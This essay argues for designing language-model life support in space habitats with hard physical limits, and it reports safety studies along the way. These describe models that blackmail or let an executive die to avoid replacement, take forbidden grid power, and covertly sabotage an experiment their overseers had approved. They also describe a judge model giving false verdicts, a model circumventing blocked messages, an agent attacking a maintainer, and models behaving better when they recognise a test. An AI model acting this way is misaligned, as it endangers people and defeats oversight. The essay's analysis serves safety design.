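A language model usually has habits from its general training and gets its goal from written instructions. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether such models would protect a person when their instructions conflicted with doing so. Its study, *Agentic Misalignment*, put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In most of the scenarios the models could blackmail someone or leak secrets, but in one they could let a man die.

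In that scenario, the model had instructions to serve American interests, and it learned that an executive was about to replace it with a model with different goals. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, which set off an automatic call to the emergency services. The model could cancel such calls, a power meant for drills and false alarms. Its instructions said to cancel only if it was certain the alarm was false, and warned that cancelling might affect the occupants' safety.

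The table shows how often each of ten models cancelled the call in 100 runs. The last column shows how often they blackmailed the executive in a separate scenario with the same goal and threat of replacement.

| Model | Cancelled the rescue | Blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 95% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 96% |
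| Claude Opus 4 | 65% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 79% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 65% |

The last four or five models seem to have treated a death as much worse than blackmail, but whether the harm was death or blackmail made little difference for the first five.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the cancellations. Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had no motive to let the executive die, and it kept only the ten models that cancelled the call in 1 per cent of those runs or fewer.

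Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely contrived" and doesn't think anyone should set up a model this way. It built its scenarios so that causing harm looked like the only way for the model to reach its goal. In real life there would usually be other options, and Anthropic says the models preferred ethical ones when they had them. The risk in a habitat would be

P(harm) = P(conflict) × P(harm, given a conflict)

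and the test measures only the second factor. The first is probably small, though a habitat has some of the ingredients. Crews and controllers replace software as routine maintenance, and a person trapped in bad air is an emergency that life support software exists to handle. Nor did a model always need both motives to misbehave. When it faced replacement by a model with the same goals as its own, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs.

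Telling Claude Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety, and not to use people's private affairs as leverage, only reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. An instruction to keep the crew alive is worth including, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard. The fictional firm could have protected its executive more simply by wiring the oxygen alarm directly to the emergency services, with no way for the email software to cancel it.

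Shortages are a more ordinary source of conflict. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a game where each had to keep its power supply going for 13 turns. The copies could share a battery, or they could take power from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes, which their instructions forbade. The study tested 11 models, all now old. Some almost never took power from the grid, while others took it up to 36 times in a game, even when they had enough to survive without it. Nearly half of the models behaved worse when power was scarce.

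The copies also rarely gave each other power. Those that followed the rule survived only half the time, although sharing would have saved them all. A habitat that runs a language model has to power the model's computer from the same supply as the heaters and fans, so the model should not control how much power it gets.

### Better scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on the original tests. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the company's misalignment evaluation, with no blackmail.

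*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced misconduct in such tests. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of conversations, without examples of a model using tools such as email. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios resembling the tests. This reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their ethical dilemmas, reduced misconduct as much as the best of these example sets and also improved behaviour on a separate, broader assessment.

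Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can raise its score without much improving its behaviour elsewhere, just as a life-support controller could improve its sensor reading by freshening only the air around the sensor. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised the test. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

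Kutasov and colleagues used evaluations that covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The results are encouraging but only indirect evidence about how a current model would treat the trapped executive. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Designers tend to name a habitat's software, so they should test it under the name the crew will use.

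### New failures in newer models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models for other failures, again in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant had objected to an experiment, but its team later approved it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those. The 11 other models tested each interfered openly in between 2 and 13 of their 20 runs, and only one of them hid its interference, in a single run.

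Hidden interference could be more dangerous to a crew than open refusal. Suppose the crew lowers the oxygen target before a job with a fire risk, and the model classifies the new target as too low. If it refuses openly, the crew can contest the refusal or set the valve by hand. If it reports the new target but keeps the old one, they start the job with more oxygen in the air, and a higher fire risk, than they expect.

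Having a second model monitor the first may not solve this. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI that had refused on ethical grounds had followed its instructions. They told the judges that a verdict of "not compliant" would help to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong verdict 74 per cent of the time, compared with only 3 per cent when the consequence was reversed. Much stricter wording raised its accuracy to 92 per cent, and models from other companies made far fewer mistakes in this setting. Still, two models with similar values can fail together, as can computers running the same program.

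In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Management told the model to drop the matter, and the company's systems blocked its messages to outsiders. The model then gave a frightened employee the evidence and helped her word a question about the result for a channel shared with safety researchers at other organisations. The case is uncomfortable because the concern was legitimate. It also matters for proposals such as *ARIA*, which require a person to confirm every action, because a model can persuade that person to act.

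These numbers aren't a reliable way to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output in 12 of its 20 runs also included a remark that it might be in a test. Misbehaviour can also go undetected in 20 runs, since a model that misbehaves 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of showing none.

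Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, tested models that had orders to protect the crew of a simulated lunar habitat. The study found that messages from outside could persuade some models to shut down the crew's air equipment, although newer models mostly resisted better.

### A real target

The people in all of these tests were invented, but Lynch and colleagues also mention an incident outside testing that involved a real person. An autonomous AI agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a man who helps to maintain the library rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. One incident can't show how often agents do this.

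Recognising that an action is wrong doesn't reliably stop a model from taking it. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, some models described blackmail as unethical in their written reasoning and then blackmailed someone anyway. A model's promise in an interview to put the crew first is therefore poor evidence of how it would operate the valves.

Using several models together could create another problem, because each may leave a fault for another to handle. *ARIA*, for example, would give each subsystem of a habitat its own agent. If the air agent detects rising carbon dioxide but treats the power agent's decision to cut the fan as justified, neither may act. The system's designers should make one agent responsible for reporting any drop in airflow, whatever the cause, and test whether it does so when the other agents raise no alarm.

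### What happens after the halt

Suppose people can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. If the model is writing code in a data centre, the halt leaves it close to a safe state, because people can then take their time finding out what went wrong.

In a habitat, how much 35 seconds matters depends on the hazard. With the scrubber off, carbon dioxide in the example cabin rises by less than 0.01 mmHg in that time. But if a model opened a vent 13 cm across, the leak formula gives a fall in cabin pressure from 101 to about 40 kPa in the same time. The inspired oxygen pressure would be 53 mmHg, compared with 88 at Vostok, and it would fall further in the time someone needs to notice and give the order. No halt system can make it safe for a model to control such a vent, so a mechanical stop or a separate lock has to keep it shut.

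The problem gets harder from the 36th second, because the scrubber still has to swap its beds and the crew still need oxygen. If the bed swaps and oxygen supply depended on the model's output, the crew would be reluctant to stop a model they distrusted, because stopping it would leave them with no controller.

### Limits the model cannot change

The solution is to have simple controllers run the equipment all the time, each with its own sensor and power supply. The model can request a different target, which the controllers accept only within fixed limits. When someone halts the model, the requests stop and the controllers keep running the equipment. This design needs little more than the simple control that Boulanger and Jones thought adequate for life support.

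A limit has to act early enough for the backup to work. If L is the highest acceptable level, g the fastest rate at which the level could rise, and d the delay before the backup takes effect, the controller should step in at

trip level = L − g·d

For carbon dioxide, suppose L is 3 mmHg and the backup scrubber needs half an hour to warm up. Four people at ordinary activity raise the level by 0.7 mmHg an hour, so the trip level is about 2.65 mmHg. If one of them exercises, the rate rises to about 1.8 mmHg an hour and the trip level drops to 2.1. In a spacecraft where the level is normally near 2, that would leave a model almost no room to operate. A backup that started within five minutes would raise the trip level to about 2.85, even during exercise, so designers could give the model more freedom at the same risk.

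Choosing what to limit is harder than choosing the numbers. The program that starved its simulated crew obeyed its rules, because those rules specified only when the mission ended. The limits should reflect the conditions people can live in comfortably, and they have to cover oxygen and carbon dioxide separately as well as total pressure. They should also cover supplies, because a model could keep the cabin air perfect while venting oxygen overboard, and nobody monitoring only the air would notice. Four people use 3.2 kg of oxygen a day, so the controller might release up to 4 kg a day and require a person's approval for more.

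In some emergencies, the right action will lie outside the limits, such as venting a module to put out a fire. A fixed controller would block that action, and people could die. It seems better to let the crew lift a limit with a physical key than to let the model lift it by making a convincing argument.

The simple controllers can fail too. At NASA's water plant, the control loops crashed along with the software above them. Crews could test for this by halting the model, perhaps for a day each month, and watching whether the air and water stay within limits. The drill would also let them practice running the habitat without the model.

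### What would justify more than advice

Language models can already produce control commands. In *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control*, Jain and Linares (2026) trained a small language model on four simulated problems, including raising a spacecraft's orbit and stopping its tumbling. The model writes an explanation and then a series of numbers, which a separate program extracts. Jain and Linares hope the explanations will help people check the model's decisions. But they also say the model learned to produce these explanations in training, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the numbers after it are right.

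A record of good decisions would be better evidence, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a model sets an air target once an hour for three years, or about 26,000 times. If the chance of a fatal command over that period is to stay below 1 per cent, fewer than one command in 2.6 million can be fatal. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which in this case is nearly eight million commands.

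Independent limits on the model's commands greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the limits would fail to stop one dangerous command in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the model's failures, the model can issue dangerous commands 1,000 times as often at the same overall risk. The number of trials then drops to about 7,900, or 11 months of hourly commands. Engineers could run these trials in a ground chamber with the model in "shadow" mode, recording its commands and comparing them with what the simple controllers actually do. Most of the trials should include faults, some of them new to the model, because weeks without faults would provide little evidence of safety.

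The trials should also include the conflicts that made earlier models misbehave. Engineers could tell the model that the crew plan to replace it, let power run short, or have the crew give an order that conflicts with its goals. Engineers should also make some trials hard for the model to distinguish from ordinary operation. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated.

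This evidence applies only to one version of the model. A new version might be better in every respect, but it would be a new part in the air system, so the 11 months would start again. A ship on its way to Mars should probably keep the version that passed, even if much better ones become available on Earth.

A model that passed would first be allowed to make small adjustments to slow functions, such as speeding up the scrubber before an exercise session. If it set a poor target but reported it accurately, engineers could correct the target and continue. After a single false report about the equipment, the model should go back to only giving advice, however good its other decisions had been.

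## Whose orders the life-support software should follow

A model that passed all those trials would accept correction from people, but people can disagree about what needs correcting. NASA's override rule gives control to "the crew" without specifying which member. Each occupant wants enough air, and the commander is responsible for everyone aboard. Controllers on Earth are running a mission, the owner has invested in the equipment, and a state may care most about its own citizens or its secrets. These interests usually coincide because everyone wants the crew alive, but they may conflict in a shortage.

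### Commanders and captains

*Space Flight*, a part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, reprints the code of conduct that the space station's partners wrote for its crews. Under the code, the commander is the highest authority among the people on board and may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to carry out the job. That power covers the equipment, the crew and, where safety requires it, their personal belongings.

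The commander's authority must be consistent with that of the flight director, who runs the station from the ground at all times. The commander can change the crew's routine on their own authority to deal with contingencies or urgent safety work. Otherwise the commander carries out the mission under the flight director's direction, and they must keep the flight director fully and accurately informed. The two rarely have to argue during an emergency, because the Flight Rules record decisions made before the mission.

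On its other missions, NASA gives the commander "absolute authority" to protect the people and the spacecraft, by physical force if necessary. The commander answers to the flight director only in normal conditions. However, the head of NASA, or a delegate, decides when a commander is no longer fit to command. Near Mars, a crew could wait 44 minutes for that decision while a commander short of oxygen kept giving orders. These rules also don't cover commercially licensed flights, so a company's commander would need to get these powers from another source.

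A submarine captain has more independence. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), part of the US Navy's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the captain's responsibility "absolute" and gives the captain matching authority. That includes operating and repairing the ship's equipment, and therefore its air plant. Captains who depart from their orders do so on their own responsibility and must report it immediately.

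The same regulations cover harbour pilots, whose role resembles that of advisory software. A pilot is "merely an adviser", and having one aboard does not relieve the captain of responsibility. In the Panama Canal, though, the pilot controls the ship's movement. The law can therefore give a specialist authority over one task in one place, under a rule everyone knows in advance. Software could get authority over the air supply in the same way, although neither set of regulations provides for that.

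### Cockell's argument about oxygen

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks chains of command like these could become dangerous in a permanent settlement. He set out the argument in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* and has developed it since.

People on Mars have to manufacture their air, so whoever controls the machines can withhold it, and the threat alone is enough to coerce them. A government on Earth can take away people's money or lock them up, but it can't easily stop a whole town from breathing. A dissenter on Mars who wants to leave needs a spacesuit, another habitat that will let them in, or a seat on a ship, and the same people may control all of these. Scientific American's *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies* imagines a company town that owns the air and water, where residents are still working off the loan that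 paid for their passage.

Cockell (2015) points out in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* that lethal surroundings make many strict rules necessary, so it is hard to tell a necessary rule from coercion. For example, if the software halves the airflow to one compartment, the purpose may be to save power or to punish whoever sleeps there.

Waller, in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, expects authoritarian rule to be the norm. Mission crews and companies are already hierarchies, and settlers who can't leave can only stay loyal or protest. Protest looks like a threat to safety in a place where one mistake could kill everyone.

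### Dispersed machines and open records

Cockell's remedy is "freedom engineering", which treats liberty as a design requirement alongside safety. Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) summarises the main idea as having many oxygen producers with spare capacity, ideally one machine in each habitat. The model is MOXIE, a NASA experiment that made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. MOXIE needs a catalyst, so a would-be tyrant could still control the oxygen by seizing the catalyst supply instead of the machines.

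In an interview for Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell also proposes a compulsory minimum oxygen capacity, with suppliers competing to provide more. He wants public records of who produces and pays for oxygen, term limits for safety officials, and residents chosen by lot to attend meetings about air and water and report on them. He would even limit the cameras and microphones that engineers use to check a habitat's structure, because they can also be used to watch people.

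Dispersal is expensive. MOXIE made about 12 grams of oxygen an hour at its best, and a person uses about 34, so each settler would need three of them running flat out. It can also make individuals less safe. If four people each depend on a separate supply with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given month, the chance that at least one of them loses it is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent.

Pipes between the supplies would let neighbours help each other, but somebody would then control the valves. Cockell replies that settlements need spare machines for safety anyway, so protecting liberty may add only a modest cost. That is plausible for a town, but a four-person ship probably can't carry four oxygen generators. It could instead keep a few days' oxygen in a bottle in each compartment.

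### What might restrain a ruler

Rulers need the people who make their air, as Cockell says in an interview with Britt, *Mutually Assured Destruction Will End Space War*. If oxygen workers stayed at home, the authorities would have to settle with them quickly and without force.

Automation weakens this restraint. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that AI loyal to one person could replace them. The paper is mainly about armies, but its reasoning also applies to an oxygen plant. In NASA's 1997 chamber test, software cut the hours at the life support console by more than four-fifths. A similar cut in a habitat would leave far fewer people who could go on strike. Regular practice at running the plant by hand would therefore help protect a crew from abuse of power as well as from technical failure.

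The engineer Robert Zubrin, quoted in Darwinian Conservatism's *Can a City on Mars Secure Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Happiness?* (2024), raises a different objection, that Martian cities will compete for immigrants and nobody will move to a tyranny. Cockell accepts that a tyrannical settlement might eventually fail for lack of recruits, but the people already there would still be stuck.

Ships are the best counterexample to Cockell's fears. Submarine crews don't vote on how their air supply is run, and strict command has mostly served them well. But their voyages end within months, and a captain who abuses the crew can expect to face a court. Similar limits apply to a Mars expedition, but not to a settlement where people spend their lives.

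*Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (2025) accepts that some decisions in space will be too quick for a vote, and that a group that controls the infrastructure could use it for political ends. One way to divide decisions is by how soon they take effect. A commander has to be able to seal a leaking module at once, but a change in everyone's oxygen ration can wait for a discussion.

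### Ten days of oxygen, thirteen days to rescue

Suppose the oxygen generator in the example cabin fails permanently but the scrubber keeps working. The tanks hold 32 kg of oxygen, enough to last four people ten days at 0.8 kg each a day. A rescue ship will arrive in 13 days.

One person needs 10.4 kg to last that long, so the tanks can support

32 / 10.4 ≈ 3.1 people.

A controller told to maximise the number of survivors could conclude that one person has to die. It would have to kill that person within a day, because three people would use 31.2 kg, leaving 0.8 kg for the fourth, which is one day's supply. The killing would have to happen before anyone knew whether the ship might come early.

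A person's oxygen use isn't fixed at 0.8 kg a day. Someone lying down uses roughly 0.55 kg. If three people rest and one stays on watch, they use 2.45 kg a day in total, and the tanks last 13 days with about 150 grams to spare. Letting the inspired oxygen pressure in the cabin fall to NASA's long-term minimum of 127 mmHg frees about 4.3 kg more, enough for another day and three-quarters, so all four can live, though without much margin.

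The US Navy plans for a similar emergency. According to the National Research Council's *Review of Submarine Escape Action Levels for Selected Chemicals* (2002), a rescue vehicle could take up to ten days to reach a sunken submarine. Most of the crew would lie in their bunks with their eyes closed, partly to save oxygen. The navy sets limits for toxic gases beforehand, one for exposures of up to ten days and a higher one for up to 24 hours. A computer program combines the gas readings with the depth, the crew's condition and other facts, but the senior officer decides whether to try to escape. Breathing sets raise the air pressure for everyone, so below the 24-hour limit only people with severe symptoms use them, whatever their rank.

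In the cabin, the different parties might give orders like these. The orders are invented, and the responses are inferences from the arguments above.

| Who | Possible order | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Everyone rests except one person on watch | Obey, and show the crew how long the oxygen will last |
| One occupant | Raise the oxygen target because I feel breathless | Tell the others, check the air, and show what the change would cost |
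| Three occupants | Shut off the air to the fourth | Refuse and alert all four |
| Flight director | Let the oxygen fall to 127 mmHg | Obey once the crew agree |
| Flight director | Hide a delay to the rescue ship | Refuse |
| Owner | Keep running an experiment that uses oxygen | Refuse until the shortage is over |
| State | Save extra oxygen for our own citizen | Refuse |

The software should refuse openly, but it should not lock doors or take command. A commander might still close the fourth person's valve by hand, using the same controls that protect the crew from bad software. The defence against that has to be physical. Anyone in a compartment should be able to open its air valve from the inside, and its hatch when the pressure on both sides is equal.

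### Deciding before anyone is short of air

If the rescue ship were 20 days away, the four of them would last less than 15 days, even by resting and using the cabin's reserve. Three people who only lay down would need about 33 kg and might survive. Software that never chooses a victim has a drawback here, because it could let all four die when sacrificing one might save the other three.

Having the crew agree on a rule before launch is still better than letting the controller choose. None of them knows yet who will be ill, unpopular or least useful, so they all have a reason to want a fair rule. They can read it, argue about it, and refuse to fly. A controller that chose at the time would rely on estimates of each person's health or value to the mission, so anyone able to edit a medical record could change who died.

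The rule might call for volunteers or for drawing lots, and the software should have no part in carrying it out. Agreeing to the rule might not make it lawful. In 1884 an English court rejected two shipwrecked sailors' plea of necessity and convicted them of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him.

A rule about rationing can also distract people from the cabin's design. In the collection that Cockell edited, the novelist Stephen Baxter discusses "The Cold Equations", a 1954 story in which a pilot must eject a young stowaway because his ship has too little fuel for her extra weight. The critic Paul Kincaid objected that human choices killed her, not the laws of physics. Human choices also determine how much oxygen the cabin carries. Designers could supply four people for three more days by adding 9.6 kg of oxygen, plus the tank.

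### Records the occupants can read

The space station's code entitles crew members to see their own medical data and the rules that apply to them. The navy's regulations count automatic data logs as official records, but that doesn't mean a sailor may read them. Cockell's public records of oxygen production go further than either.

For software that controls air, it seems reasonable to extend these rights to the tank levels, the air readings, the limits in force, and every order, along with the name of whoever gave it. In the shortage above, the fourth occupant would then see any attempt to close the valve, even a failed one. A recorder on the simple controllers should keep a separate copy of this information so that neither the software nor its owner can alter the record.

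If everyone in a small habitat can see all the life-support data, they can tell from the carbon dioxide readings for each sleeping compartment who spent the night where. To protect privacy, the shared log could show only totals for the whole cabin. Each compartment's readings would be open only to the people who sleep in it and, in an emergency, to anyone looking for a fault.

### Limits that need more than one person

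No single party, including the commander, should be able to change certain limits, such as the minimum oxygen level. Lowering it could require two physical keys, one held by the commander and the other by an occupant chosen by lot each month, which borrows Cockell's idea for overseeing meetings. Any change should apply to everyone aboard, so that the people who lower the limit have to breathe the same air. People on Earth could propose a change but not make one, because they don't breathe that air.

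Raising the minimum oxygen level can be unsafe, because going from 127 mmHg back to the normal sea-level amount would use up the 4.3 kg of oxygen that the crew in the example may need at the end. Raising it should therefore also take two keys, but anyone should be able to open an oxygen bottle by hand for a person who is struggling to breathe.

All of this fails if the owner can replace the limits with a software update, so the limits belong in the simple controllers, which should accept changes only when someone on board turns the keys. Engineers could also test the software's loyalties by sending it the same order under each party's name. If it refused to cut off a compartment when an occupant gave the order but obeyed the owner, that would be a serious fault. Forethought warns that such loyalties can be hard to detect, and the test would probably miss one that responds only to a secret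 phrase. The valve inside the compartment therefore has to work whatever the test shows.
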